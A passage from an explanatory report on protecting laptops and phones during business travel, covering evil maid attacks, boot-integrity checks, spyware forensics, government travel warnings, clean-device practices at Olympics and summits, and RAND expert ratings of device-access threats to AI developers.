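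### Making the laptop prove itself

Despite the TPM's check, a fake prompt can still collect the owner's password, delete itself and restart the computer. In *Anti Evil Maid 2 Turbo Edition*, the developer Matthew Garrett (mjg59) points out that it could present the restart as part of installing updates, which only the most paranoid owner would question.

Joanna Rutkowska's solution lets owners check a laptop's startup code before typing the password. Invisible Things Lab's *Anti Evil Maid* (2011) explains that the owner chooses a secret phrase or photo, which the TPM releases only if that code is unchanged. If the secret does not appear, the owner does not type the password. The laptop shows no separate warning, because an intruder's program could leave it out.

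This check should reveal the classic evil maid attack every time, provided the owner notices that the phrase is missing. However, someone who has seen the phrase can put it in a fake prompt. The owner's own changes cause false alarms. Changing the laptop's boot order can hide the phrase, and Kicksecure notes that any change to the firmware settings requires setting up the check again.

Heads, open-source computer firmware, replaces the phrase with a six-digit code that changes over time, so an intruder who sees one code cannot reuse it later. The owner checks that the code matches one on a phone. But Heads does not repeat the check when a laptop wakes from sleep. A thief could also swap the laptop for a lookalike that displays the code relayed from the real one.

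A more serious problem on some computers is that an intruder who can run software on them can reset the TPM and feed it false measurements, so that altered firmware still produces the right code. The Heads documentation lists 21 groups of boards with a TPM, and the check is unreliable on seven of them. In 2022 Gebhard recommended hardened laptops such as the NitroPad, on which an evil maid attack was nearly impossible to hide. One NitroPad model, the NS50, is now among the seven. The Heads developers expect it to be vulnerable because tests confirmed the flaw on a laptop with the same chipset. Disk encryption that needs a passphrase still works on all of these boards.

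An employer can run a similar check through remote attestation. The TPM signs its record of the startup code, and the laptop sends it to the employer's server. The server compares the record with the expected values before letting the laptop onto the network. The traveler doesn't have to notice anything, and a server that knows about each firmware update should raise fewer false alarms. The announcement of Garrett's Chaos Computer Club talk, *Beyond Anti Evil Maid*, warned that such proofs might still not be enough, given the state of modern hardware.

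Measured boot also covers only the startup code. YellowKey works through genuine Microsoft software, and if an intruder then left spyware among the ordinary files on the drive, the measurements at the next start would not change. The table presents judgments based on how each check works, not on measured detection rates.

| Check | Drive copied, nothing changed | Startup code altered | Spyware added to the unlocked drive | Recorder wired to the keyboard |
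|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing drive and firmware before and after | No | Usually | Only if the laptop stayed off and the whole drive is compared | No |
| Sealed screws or case switch | Only if the intruder opened the case | Only if the intruder opened the case | Only if the intruder opened the case | Yes, unless the intruder defeats it |
| Anti Evil Maid or Heads | No | Usually | No | No |
| Remote attestation | No | Usually | No | No |

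### What phones remember

Traces of an intrusion can survive on a phone for years. Citizen Lab's *Russia Breaks Into Human Rights Activist’s Phone With Cellebrite* describes an iPhone 12 that Russian authorities took from the activist Andrey Pivovarov. He contacted Citizen Lab in fall 2025, and it found traces of Cellebrite's tools from around June 17, 2021, when the authorities had the phone. Investigators can seldom check their work against the other side's records, but the authorities had given Pivovarov their own forensic report during his prosecution, and it agrees with Citizen Lab's finding, according to Access Now, a digital rights group.

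Pivovarov's MacBook could easily have produced a false alarm. Its records showed failed logins on June 17, 2021, and then a successful one. In *Forensic tools as instruments of repression*, Fortuna (2026) explains that the battery had run down in custody and the clock was wrong. The successful login actually took place in November 2024, after Pivovarov got the laptop back.

Kenyan police seized a Samsung phone from the activist Boniface Mwangi. Citizen Lab's *Not Safe for Politics* reports traces of Cellebrite's software on the phone from July 20 and 21, 2025, while the police had it. Both men knew that officials had taken their phones. Their cases show that extraction can leave traces, but not how often it does.

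Anyone with some technical skill can run Mobile Verification Toolkit, a free program that compares a phone's records with known signs of particular spyware. A match is a good reason to call an expert, but a clean result means much less because an implant written for one executive may not be on any list of known signs. The toolkit's *Introduction* warns that public lists cannot establish that a phone is clean.

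Restarting a phone can destroy evidence. Investigators used to find traces of old Pegasus and Predator spyware infections in a log that iPhones added to at each shutdown. Some spyware cleared this log, so the security company iVerify treated an empty one as suspicious. iOS 26, released in September 2025, began overwriting the log at every restart. According to iVerify's *Key IOCs for Pegasus and Predator Spyware Cleaned With iOS 26 Update*, anyone who updated and restarted lost the older evidence, and an empty log was no longer a strong sign of infection. Frielingsdorf (2026) reports in *With iOS 26.2 Release, Apple Reverses Course on Shutdown.log* that Apple reversed the change in iOS 26.2, but newer versions of the spyware no longer leave these traces.

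Apple also warns users it believes mercenary spyware has targeted. In August 2026 it sent a round of warnings to users in 110 countries, according to TechRepublic's *Apple Warns Users in 110 Countries of Mercenary Spyware* (2026). Apple calls them high-confidence alerts but does not reveal what triggers them. An alert indicates that someone targeted the user, but not whether the attack worked. Apple designed the alerts for expensive commercial spyware, so travelers should not expect one after a border officer copies their phone.

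Amnesty International's *Android Intrusion Logging as a new source of data* (2026) describes an Android feature that Google developed with Amnesty's help to record evidence of tampering. The feature logs each time someone unlocks the phone, commands sent over a cable, and apps that someone installs or removes. The phone encrypts these logs and backs them up to the owner's Google account, so the evidence can survive if an intruder deletes traces from the phone. The feature could probably have recorded the installation of an app like the one on Kirill Parubets's phone.

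In *Android Intrusion Logs*, Gillies and Carthy-Wilmot tested Android's intrusion logging on a Pixel 10 Pro for iVerify. The log recorded all 19 commands that a colleague sent to the phone by cable during one three-minute test. But it does not record which Wi-Fi networks the phone joined or where a new app came from, and the latest 12 to 24 hours may be missing until the next backup. The owner has to switch the feature on before the trip, and at launch only Google's Pixel phones had it.

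### Inspecting, wiping or throwing away

Lee spent a few hours before and after every trip checking a $700 laptop but still could not be sure it was clean. If a specialist costs $100 an hour, six hours of checking costs nearly as much as a new machine. That supports Kicksecure's view that it may be safer to discard a suspect device than to inspect it. Gebhard also mentions the option of traveling with a disposable device and assuming from the start that someone has compromised it.

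Wiping a device costs less than discarding it, but erases only the drive. The Intercept reports that the Italian company Hacking Team sold firmware malware that reinfected Windows even after the owner had erased the drive and reinstalled everything. Wiping also doesn't remove a recorder wired to the keyboard or altered firmware in other components.

Wiping or discarding a device does not recover what an intruder has copied, so the employer should revoke the traveler's old sessions and passwords before dealing with the hardware.

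Wiping also destroys evidence, so a company that wipes every device on return will never learn whether anyone is attacking its staff. Lee argues that checking devices is worthwhile even when it finds nothing, because it forces attackers to take more trouble. A large employer could learn far more than he did by recording the state of each laptop before departure, then copying the drive and firmware on return before wiping anything. If its staff made 300 trips in a year and the checks detected nothing, the upper bound on the rate of tampering that the checks could reveal would be about 1% per trip.

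Nobody sealed Nadine's laptop or copied its firmware before she left, so a specialist would have nothing from before the trip to compare it with. Having an expert examine her iPhone would be reasonable, since an officer held it for three hours, but her employer should replace the laptop rather than let her connect it to the office network.

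## Government and employer warnings for business travel

Government agencies and employers warn business travelers that someone may copy or infect their devices abroad. Most travelers see these warnings but never a forensic report or a trial record. A few of the warnings describe a method in detail, but hardly any give a case, a date or a number. A warning's credibility depends mostly on how specific it is and what its issuer could have known.

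### The Dutch account of laptop tampering

The most specific account comes from the Dutch intelligence service AIVD, which issued *Cybersecurity Advisory Risks of malware infection when travelling to China* (2025) and describes the method on its website. According to AIVD, intruders get to a laptop when its owner leaves it behind for a dinner, meeting or other gathering. They first copy the drive, then install malware, usually through the USB port. If the drive is encrypted, for example with BitLocker, they have to physically open the laptop to get around the encryption, which can leave visible marks.

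It makes sense for intruders to copy a drive before infecting it, because they will still have everything that was on it that day even if the employer later finds the malware.

An undamaged case is weak evidence that a computer has not been compromised, though. Bitpixie and YellowKey, two of the laboratory attacks on BitLocker's default setting, unlock the drive without opening the case. AIVD may have been describing only what intruders had already done.

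AIVD advises travelers to carry a temporary laptop and phone with only the information and apps they need, and not to connect these devices to their email, messaging or social media accounts. The rule on accounts is strict, since an engineer who followed it could not read work email on either device during the trip.

AIVD also recommends disk encryption with multifactor pre-boot authentication, so that the laptop starts only after the owner has proved their identity in more than one way. It considers encryption without this relatively easy for state-sponsored attackers to break, which agrees with the laboratory results. Besides BitLocker, it names two products it has assessed, Hiddn Safedisk and PRIM'X Cryhod. It also advises blocking programs from running from USB sticks or the desktop and download folders. This makes it harder to install malware while Windows is running, but would not stop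 someone who starts the laptop from a USB stick and writes to the unlocked drive.

AIVD, the Dutch intelligence and security service, advises travelers to keep their laptops with them rather than in the room safe. It also advises them to use a separate device for apps provided by or linked to the Chinese government, and not to connect equipment used on the trip to their employer's network afterward.

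The April 2024 edition of AIVD's *Op reis naar het buitenland*, a Dutch-language brochure for all destinations, covers visits to buildings where visitors must give up their phones. AIVD advises leaving the phone with a colleague who stays outside. A traveler who is alone should switch it off, seal it in a tamper-evident bag and preferably put it in a locker to which the traveler holds the key, unlike the guard-controlled locker where Nadine's phone spent two hours.

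The Los Alamos researchers defeated all 94 seal designs they tested, so the brochure's claim that nobody can open a properly closed bag without visibly damaging it is too strong. The brochure also warns that employers sometimes have to destroy a device after a trip because it is no longer safe to use.

### Outside support for the Dutch account

AIVD's *Cyber threats and advisories* says the service bases its advisories on its own "intelligence research", but AIVD publishes no cases from that research. The two outside sources it suggests for further reading are Microsoft's guide to BitLocker and a 2022 publication by the security company ESET about a spying group called TA410.

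ESET saw TA410 target foreigners in China at least twice, with victims including a French academic and a member of a South Asian country's diplomatic mission. The group's most complex malware, FlowCloud, could copy the clipboard, take pictures with the camera and start recording audio when sound near the laptop passed 65 decibels, about the level of a loud conversation. But ESET describes TA410 breaking in through phishing emails and flaws in internet-facing servers, not through physical access to laptops.

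Hayashi, Ozawa and Koike, security analysts at NTT Security, found FlowCloud at several Japanese organizations from early 2022. The infections began with a USB stick. Takeuchi reported in *USB flows in the Great River* (2023) that the targets were the China branch offices of Japanese organizations, including media and manufacturing companies. When someone runs the program on the stick, it displays a prompt in Chinese to confirm installation on the C drive.

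A person was probably sitting at the computer, but neither investigation established who. Takeuchi says an attacker might choose USB because it can reach networks that are cut off from the internet and because it makes infection easy. The malware can spread by itself from stick to computer, an employee may mistake it for ordinary software, or a spy can plug in the stick by hand. Hayashi and colleagues think the question on the screen helps the malware pass as a normal installer, which suggests that an employee was deceived. The malware and the USB port fit AIVD's account, but the infected machines were office computers, not travelers' laptops.

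The best support for AIVD's account comes from the case against the Chinese intelligence officer Yanjun Xu, in which US prosecutors described the same use of dinner invitations. It is therefore reasonable to believe that Chinese intelligence officers have used roughly the method AIVD describes, though it is still unknown how many travelers they have used it on.

Other Dutch warnings are much broader. In April 2018 the foreign ministry wrote to 165 businesses and research institutions joining Prime Minister Mark Rutte on a trade mission to China. The ministry told them to assume that China constantly monitors every computer and phone that enters the country, according to Dutch News' *Businesses warned to take ’empty phones and laptops’ on China trade mission* (2018). This is a cautious assumption for planning a trip, not a finding about what happens to each device.

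### American and British guidance

The United States and Britain share some of their advice through a campaign for technology startups, which they launched in October 2024 with Australia, Canada and New Zealand. The American version, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Secure Innovation*, includes travel guidance and warns that hostile actors can operate more easily abroad than in the United States. It also notes that China can compel people and organizations to help its intelligence agencies, and that Russia can monitor communications through its SORM interception system. The US government has since archived the website and no longer updates it.

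Researchers have a separate American guide, the NSF SECURE Center's *Secure Travel Guide*, which is meant to protect unpublished results, intellectual property and personal information.

The British government publishes less about particular countries. UK Government Security's *Travel Securely this Summer* says civil servants must check their department's policy before taking official devices abroad, because some countries may be off limits. The fuller guidance requires a sign-in. Like AIVD, the police advice site ProtectUK says hotel safes are unsuitable for sensitive information.

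Britain's Ministry of Justice publishes more detailed advice. *General advice on taking equipment abroad* tells staff to avoid public chargers and not to connect a phone to a vehicle by USB or Bluetooth, because all of these can download information from the phone. There are still no confirmed victims of data theft through public chargers. The ministry's advice on demands to unlock a device is more useful. It says that how hard staff should try to prevent access depends on how sensitive the data is, and that they should not risk their own safety. An employer could adopt that rule for any country, although the legal consequences of refusing differ greatly between countries.

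### Berkeley Lab's ban

Berkeley Lab, a US Energy Department research laboratory in California, bans its staff from taking government-owned laptops or tablets to any country on the department's list of "Foreign Countries of Risk". The ban covers official and private trips, even if the traveler only changes planes in a listed country.

Berkeley Lab allows exceptions for legitimate business needs and asks staff to start the approval process at least a month before leaving. It also lends laptops. Before any foreign trip, it recommends logging out of password managers, deleting passwords saved in the browser and making sure the lab password isn't used anywhere else, since someone may ask for it during the trip.

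Berkeley Lab's reason for the ban is more informative than most warnings because the lab is reporting what happened to its own equipment. It states that foreign governments have become more likely to track or seize its devices, on both official and personal trips, and that other national laboratories and US agencies have seen a similar rise. Seizures are also hard to mistake, because the employee has to account for the missing laptop.

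Tracking is harder to detect, and the lab doesn't explain how it knows about the tracking. It also doesn't give a number or name a country, so the rise in seizures could be from two a year to five or from 20 to 50. The statement is good evidence that governments take laboratory devices from travelers, but it doesn't mention implants or copied drives, so it adds little to what is known about secret tampering.

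### The European Commission and trips to the United States

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the European Commission was giving burner phones and basic laptops to some staff traveling to the United States. The story, which the Irish Times carried as *EU issues US-bound staff with burner phones over spying fears* (2025), relied on four unnamed people. They said commissioners and senior officials going to the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and World Bank had received new guidance, modeled on the measures for trips to China and Ukraine. Officials also said the Commission had advised all US-bound staff to switch off their phones at the border and to put them in special protective sleeves if they left them unattended.

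The same day, the Commission's spokesman, Balazs Ujvari, denied that the Commission had told staff to use disposable phones on official trips to the United States, and said that no travel information sheet or other document mentioned it. LaPresse's *EU Commission use of disposable phones in US missions never indicated* (2025) quotes him as saying that the Commission had updated its advice for several countries because of rising cyber threats worldwide and changes in how it communicates.

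The Commission's denial was narrower than it first appeared. In a differently worded version of the Financial Times story, in beSpacific's *EU issues US-bound staff with burner phones over spying fears*, the Commission said only that it had given no specific written instructions about burner phones. heise online's *Data security on US trips* noted that the Commission had not denied handing out the devices. OAIMA's *EU Confirms Issuing ‘Burner Phones’ to Top Officials* (2025) reports that a spokesperson later confirmed that top officials get burner phones, but denied that the practice was new or related to the United States.

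These statements can all be true if staff already had access to burner phones and were told in person to take them to Washington. The remaining dispute is whether the United States was the reason. The unnamed officials said it was, and one said colleagues were worried about the US getting into the Commission's systems. The two sides were negotiating over tariffs at the time, so each had a motive to find out what the other would accept. But none of the officials described a compromised phone, so the episode is evidence that people in Brussels were worried, not that the US spied on these travelers.

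### China's limits on its own AI staff

China also worries about what its experts take abroad. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to visit the United States. According to The Decoder's *China's AI experts get quiet warning to skip US travel*, there was no formal ban, but officials in Shanghai, Beijing and Zhejiang province told executives in AI and other sensitive industries to travel to the US and its allies only when urgent. One startup founder canceled a US trip after receiving these instructions.

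Chinese officials reportedly feared that experts might reveal confidential details of China's progress, or that American companies might acquire Chinese technology through takeovers and licenses. They also reportedly feared that the US might detain executives to use as bargaining chips, and that skilled staff might emigrate.

By May 2026 some of this advice had become a requirement. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that people doing advanced AI work at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reported that companies were also asking senior researchers to hand in their passports, on the grounds that their work could expose them to state or commercial secrets. *中, AI·반도체 핵심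 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (정, 2026) cites a September Bloomberg report that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives needed approval too.

Since September 15, 2026, the Chinese government has also had a broader legal power to stop citizens from leaving if it believes they endanger the country's "industrial or technological security". The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) quotes the political scientist Chong Ja Ian, who thinks the terms are vague and easy to adjust. Only actual cases will show how China will use this power.

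None of these reports gives device tampering as a reason. Beijing may still be concerned about it, since the reports rely on anonymous sources who may have left out some reasons, and keeping experts at home also keeps their laptops there. But the stated fears better explain the travel restrictions, which can prevent engineers from talking, being detained or taking a job abroad in a way that issuing clean laptops cannot.

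### Copied advice and missing cases

Agencies copy from one another, so agreement between their warnings is weaker evidence than it looks. The US Department of the Interior's *Foreign Travel Electronic Devices Threat* credits a Homeland Security assessment and an older tip sheet from the US counterintelligence office. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security used nearly the same wording as that tip sheet in 2021, including the advice to empty the "Trash" and "Recent" folders after every use. Both also tell travelers to remove the battery from an unattended phone, which owners of most current phones cannot do.

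The startup campaign spread similarly, beginning as British guidance that the other four countries later adopted, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Five Eyes alliance launches ‘Secure Innovation’ campaign to protect tech startups*. Universities also pass government advice on to their staff. The University of Aberdeen's *Security When Working Overseas* recommends a clean laptop and phone, and refers travelers to guidance from Britain's protective security agency. Several of these pages may therefore repeat the same few judgments.

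Hardly any of the warnings include a case that a reader could check. AIVD's 2010 story of an executive whose laptop was held by customs for three hours gives no name, country or date. Yet the UK government's *Overseas travel advice* tells employers to use case studies when they brief travelers, because examples help people understand the advice.

Agencies and employers also have good reasons to warn more travelers than necessary. People will blame them if an engineer they didn't warn loses valuable files, but warning a thousand engineers who were never in danger mostly inconveniences the engineers, who have to work for a week on an unfamiliar laptop. An agency may issue a warning that no specific incident prompted, as the FBI did in 2023 about public chargers.

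The usual reply is that intelligence services know of cases they cannot publish, because disclosure could expose an informant or show a foreign service which kinds of tampering its opponents can detect. This is plausible, and governments seldom publish details of operations as openly as the Dutch did after the one in The Hague.

The reply is more convincing for some warnings than for others. AIVD could have learned from Microsoft's guide that an attacker may need to open an encrypted laptop. Its statement that intruders copy the drive before installing malware more likely comes from a real case, because it describes how a team behaves rather than what the hardware allows. A general instruction to assume someone is monitoring every device gives no such sign of firsthand knowledge.

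Secrecy is also a poor reason for withholding figures on devices that foreign governments seize openly. A government that took a laptop from a Berkeley Lab scientist already knows it did, so the Energy Department could publish yearly totals by country without revealing anything about its sources.

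## Clean-device rules at the Olympics and at summits

Governments that warn travelers about China and Russia also send their own officials and athletes there. Many of them take clean devices. These are laptops or phones issued for one trip with minimal data and access, then wiped, inspected or discarded afterward. In May 2026, American officials threw some of theirs into a trash can beside the president's plane. A clean device keeps old files and logins out of reach, but protects much less once the traveler opens a work account on it.

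### Beijing 2008

Two months before the Beijing Games, the US government privately warned agencies and companies about carrying electronics abroad. The Department of Homeland Security's *Foreign Travel Threat Assessment* (2008) described leaving devices at home as the best protection. It advised travelers who could not do that to buy a single-use phone locally, carry a laptop set aside for travel, use an email address with no link to their employer, and stay off their employer's computer systems. The Register (2008) reported that General Electric already told staff to leave laptops behind or take an encrypted one kept for travel.

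The Overseas Security Advisory Council, a partnership between the State Department and American companies, advised executives not to bring laptops to Beijing at all. Waterman (2008) reported in *Olympic cybersecurity warning* that the council thought clearing a laptop beforehand was not enough, because someone in China could install malware that later reached the employer's network. Many companies wiped devices on return or examined them for malware and hidden hardware.

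In CBS News' *Interview of Dr. Joel Brenner* (2008), broadcast the day before the opening ceremony, Brenner, then head of US counterintelligence, told visitors to expect that any wireless device they used in China would be compromised. He said Chinese security services could switch on a phone's microphone when the owner thought the phone was off, and he advised removing the battery. Brenner did not explain how this worked. One way is for an implant to fake the shutdown, turning off the screen while the phone keeps running.

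Public documents supported part of the warning. Chinese police had ordered hotels to install systems that could monitor guests' internet use, according to *Officials Order Hotels To Step Up Monitoring and Censorship of Internet* (2008) by the CECC, a US congressional commission on China. The evidence about devices was weaker. The Washington Times (2009) repeated Brenner's account of a visiting US security specialist whose handheld was compromised on the way from Beijing's airport to the hotel. Brenner had told a very similar story about a financial executive in 2007, so both accounts may describe the same incident.

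Alan Komet, a marketing executive at the Israeli security company Promisec, told Waterman that the company had seen no evidence that China was more aggressive than many other countries.

Investigators later found spying connected with the Games on office networks, which clean phones in Beijing would not have protected. The security company McAfee described a five-year hacking campaign whose victims included the International Olympic Committee, several national committees and the World Anti-Doping Agency. Scientific American's *No Hactivism Here* reports that the hackers were interested in these bodies just before and after the 2008 Olympics.

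### Sochi 2014

The State Department gave similar advice for the Winter Games in Sochi. The blog post *Advice from the USG on securing yourself from surveillance* quotes its suggestion that travelers take "clean" devices, remove sensitive files from any others they need and keep Wi-Fi off. CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, suggested borrowing devices and wiping them after returning home. It also warned that Russian officials might confiscate computers holding sensitive or encrypted data when their owners left the country, so travelers who encrypted a laptop to protect it from hotel intruders could lose it at the airport.

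A clean phone was still exposed to network monitoring. The journalists Andrei Soldatov and Irina Borogan reported that the FSB had modified the phone and Wi-Fi systems around Sochi so that SORM, its interception system, could reach all the traffic. They said that encrypting the Wi-Fi connection would stop casual eavesdroppers but not the FSB, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Russia's Sochi Games*. Wi-Fi encryption ends at the hotspot, and SORM collects the traffic after that point, whichever phone sent it.

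Good Morning America reported that US officials generally had to exchange their smartphones for clean devices before visiting Russia or China. This rule is better evidence of real concern than a public warning, because the government loses some of its own staff's working time by imposing it.

### Beijing 2022 and the MY2022 app

Four days before the 2022 Winter Games, the FBI urged athletes to leave their own phones at home and use temporary ones in Beijing. Olympic committees in some Western countries were giving the same advice, according to the FBI's *Potential for Malicious Cyber Activities to Disrupt the 2022 Beijing Winter Olympics* (2022). The bureau knew of no specific threat to the Games, but it mentioned an attack on the 2018 opening ceremony in PyeongChang, in which Russian hackers had used phishing emails and malicious phone apps.

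The FBI was also concerned about apps that participants had to install. Everyone attending had to use MY2022, which handled health reports, chat, voice messages and news. *Cross-Country Exposure*, a Citizen Lab study (Knockel, 2022), found that the app encrypted most data but did not verify the identity of at least five of the servers receiving it. Someone who controlled a Wi-Fi network could therefore pose as the health-customs server and read a traveler's passport details and medical history. The same attack worked on voice messages and files, and an attacker could also send false instructions to the phone. The app sent some information unencrypted, including who was messaging whom.

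Knockel reported the flaws to the organizers in December 2021 and got no reply. A new version in January still had them and added a health-code feature with the same weakness.

The Chinese government seems unlikely to have planted the flaws. It already received the customs forms, so weak encryption mostly helped other eavesdroppers, and Knockel had found similar carelessness in many Chinese apps. The developers may instead have left out the check so that the app would work in cafés and offices that intercept encrypted traffic, but Knockel had no data to confirm this. The Android version also contained a list of 2,442 mostly political or obscene terms and code for censoring them, though nothing in the app appeared to use it.

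Someone could have exploited these weaknesses, but the study does not report that anyone did. A temporary phone would have kept MY2022 away from an athlete's photos and everyday accounts, but it would not have protected the medical history the athlete typed into the app. Athletes also needed the phone 14 days before departure, when they had to install the app and start reporting their health daily.

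### The Beijing summit in May 2026

When Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, the US delegation used temporary phones and laptops. Staff left their personal devices on Air Force One in Faraday bags, which block radio signals, according to Financial News' *Throw Away Even the Commemorative Badges* (2026). The rules banned hotel Wi-Fi and shared USB chargers. Staff reported to each other mostly in person and held sensitive conversations in a temporary shielded room.

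It is less certain whether the chief executives on the trip took the same precautions. Before the visit, Fox News reported that the precautions would extend to the business delegation, which it expected to include executives from Apple, Boeing, Qualcomm and BlackRock. Business Today (2026), citing Fox News, added Nvidia to the list and said the delegation had instructions to avoid personal electronics. Those instructions do not establish which devices the executives carried.

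As staff and reporters boarded the plane home from the Trump-Xi summit, US officials made them hand over every badge and pin they had received from the Chinese side. These went into a trash can at the bottom of the stairs, along with the delegation's burner phones, according to AFP's *Showdowns and spycraft on Trump-Xi summit sidelines* (2026). The worry about gifts has a precedent from 1945, when a Soviet children's group gave the US ambassador a wooden eagle with a listening device inside. The Americans took seven years to find the device, which needed no battery because it worked only when someone aimed radio waves at it from outside.

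Financial News states that nobody had found malware or a bug in the discarded items. Neither it nor AFP says whether anyone wiped the phones first, or who emptied the trash can. The officials left the phones in Beijing, and any that were not wiped could have held the trip's calls, messages and logins.

China's embassy told Fox News that Chinese law protects personal privacy. On the flight home, a reporter asked Trump about Chinese cyberattacks, and he replied that the United States also spies on China extensively. His reply supports Komet's point that China is not the only country that spies on visitors, but it does not reduce the risk of visiting China.

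### The flight from Shenzhen

In November 2026 Trump met Xi and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen. After Air Force One took off on November 19, a crew member collected the spare phones that White House staff had used, so that officials could destroy or erase them. The Jerusalem Post's *Air Force One journalists required to surrender phones over espionage fears* reports that journalists had to put any phone they had used in China into a Faraday bag until landing. Many had left their regular devices on the plane and could use them again, but those who had used their regular phones in Shenzhen had no phone for the flight.

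Katz (2026) wrote in *Reporters' Phones Confiscated Aboard Air Force One After Trump Leaves China* that it was unclear why the phones had been confiscated, who had ordered it or when the reporters would get them back. Jennifer Jacobs of CBS, who was on the plane, attributed the confiscation to concern about espionage. Trump told NBC that they wanted to be careful and did not want people to have phones when they shouldn't, according to *Vilde tiltag* (Pedersen, 2026). Neither explanation establishes whether anyone had found a compromised phone.

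The purpose of the bags is also unclear. A Faraday bag blocks a phone's signals but does not remove malware, and an infected phone can keep recording inside the bag and send the audio later. The reporters were due to get their phones back after landing and could have connected them to their newsrooms' networks the same day. The measure therefore makes most sense as protection for the plane, since an infected phone could have revealed the plane's position or attacked its Wi-Fi.

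### What stays exposed on a clean device

A clean device is most useful when someone copies its data. If Nadine had taken a clean laptop, the border officer who held her computer for three hours on Monday would have found little besides a conference program.

The officer could still have installed an implant. A clean laptop is as easy to alter as any other laptop of the same model and settings, but a technician can check it more easily on return because its original state is known.

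The local phone company can record which numbers a clean phone calls, when, and from roughly where. If Nadine uses a new number to call her manager and her family, someone with those records can probably work out whose phone it is.

An implant can also use a phone's microphone to record a meeting, whether or not the phone holds any data, and the conversation may be worth more than the files the traveler left at home. Most current phones have no removable battery, so the phone has to stay outside the room.

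### One login to work email

The Dutch intelligence service AIVD tells travelers not to connect temporary devices to their email accounts. Suppose Nadine takes a clean laptop but breaks this rule once. On Tuesday night a colleague needs an answer, so she opens her work email in the browser, touches her security key to log in, writes for ten minutes and closes the lid.

If nobody has tampered with the laptop, she probably loses very little, even on the hotel Wi-Fi.

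If the officer installed an implant on Monday, it could expose the traveler's whole mailbox. Once she has logged in, the implant can send a copy of her session token to a thief, who may then be able to read everything in the account, including years of messages and attachments she did not open that night. The thief can download the mail directly from the server, without using the hotel's connection. At 100 megabits per second, 10 gigabytes would take about 13 minutes, unless the mail service slows or blocks bulk downloads.

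The damage may extend beyond email, because many companies use one login for mail, chat and internal documents, and the same session could open all of them. If Nadine uses a mail program instead of a browser, the program may also save recent messages on the drive, so the laptop would no longer be empty when she takes it back through customs on Friday.

Even if her employer has tied her sessions to the laptop's TPM, the implant can read mail through the laptop while she is logged in. Ending her sessions that night stops this, but a forwarding rule may remain and send the thief a copy of each new message.

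A clean laptop would probably not have protected the Olympic anti-doping official whose login the GRU captured in Rio, because the job required logging in to the athletes' database.

The temporary email address that the Department of Homeland Security suggested in 2008 would have limited Nadine's loss to one week of messages. But her colleagues would need to know the address in advance, or they might trust an impostor writing from another unfamiliar account.

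### Remote desktops and traveling with nothing

With a remote desktop, Nadine's laptop displays the screen of a computer at her office and sends back her keystrokes. If her employer blocks file transfers and copying to the clipboard, her work files stay at the office, and anyone who copies the laptop's contents gets almost nothing.

An implant can still take screenshots and record her typing. At two seconds per message, capturing 20,000 messages this way would take about 11 hours, much longer than downloading the mailbox. But an implant that can also control the mouse may open files she never intended to read, and an office computer often has access to more than email. The employer should give her a limited account for the trip and watch its logs. In 2022 the FBI advised organizations to monitor remote-desktop connections and turn off those they did not use.

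Some travelers take no device at all. A post from the security training company SANS describes visiting Asian delegations that brought presentations on write-protected USB drives and showed them on the host's computer. Write protection stops the host's computer from putting malware on the drive, though the host can still copy the presentation. Other delegations brought only printed handouts, sometimes marked individually so they could collect every copy afterward.

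The table compares these options for Nadine. It presents judgments based on how each option works, not measured losses.

| Option | What a copy of the device contains | What an implant can reach | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday laptop | Old files, saved passwords and session tokens | All of these and every account she uses | Most to lose |
| Clean laptop, no work accounts | Files from the trip | Files and conversations from the trip | No work email |
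| Clean laptop, one email login | Files from the trip, a session token and perhaps saved mail | Possibly the whole mailbox | Employer must assume someone has read her mail |
| Empty laptop with a remote desktop | Almost nothing | The screen and perhaps control of the session | Needs a fast, steady connection |
| No device | Nothing | Nothing | Hard to reach, and tempted to borrow a computer |

For a five-day conference, a clean laptop with a temporary email account would probably suit Nadine best. If she had to work on company documents every day, the remote desktop would be safer than copying them to the laptop.

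### Costs and workarounds

Working without normal access to accounts and data is usually a bigger burden than buying the clean devices. Fox News describes officials in China working for days without their contacts or normal cloud access, and passing on some messages in person. An engineer traveling alone has no aides to carry messages, as a president does, and may get less done. A clean phone also lacks the app that generates her login codes. Moving that app to the clean phone would put the second login factor for all her accounts on the device she trusts least. She can avoid this by using a physical security key instead.

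These inconveniences encourage people to break the rules. Before the May summit, journalists were advised to use phones they could wipe or discard, yet in November some still used their regular phones in Shenzhen. An employee might forward work mail to a private account before leaving, or ask a colleague to send a file through a personal chat app. Nadine likewise logged in at the hotel business centre to print a boarding pass.

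The employer usually can't monitor private accounts or borrowed computers, so a strict rule that travelers evade by using them could expose more information than letting them carry an everyday laptop that the company manages well. A colleague can reduce the temptation to evade the rule by watching the traveler's mailbox and sending only what the trip requires to the temporary account.

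## Expert ratings of the threat to AI developers

Officials can manage without their usual phones and laptops for a few days at a summit. An AI developer whose engineers travel every month would find the same precaution more disruptive, so it has more reason to ask how well an attack on their devices would work. RAND, a US research organization, has asked experts this twice. RAND (2024) scored 38 ways to steal a trained model in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended the framework in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* to cover algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems. Both studies list "physical access to devices in other locations", which includes hotel rooms and airport inspections.

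### Who gave the 2024 scores

RAND interviewed 32 people for the first study. Fourteen worked at leading AI companies, eight of them as senior security staff. Six were government security specialists and six came from the information security industry. The rest were two specialists in insider threats and four independent AI experts who had worked at leading AI organizations.

The researchers first asked experts for estimates, then showed them draft scores and asked for corrections, and finally held workshops where the experts could argue with each other. RAND says most of the experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, so the score for hotel rooms and airports may reflect the views of a few people. Some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so RAND calls each score a "center of mass" of opinion, not a mathematical average.

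The experts scored each attack from 1 to 5 for each of five levels of operational capacity (OC), RAND's scale for ranking attackers. A score of 1 means that a single operation has up to a 20% chance of success. Each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80%. The table gives RAND's definitions of the levels and its scores for access to devices away from the office.

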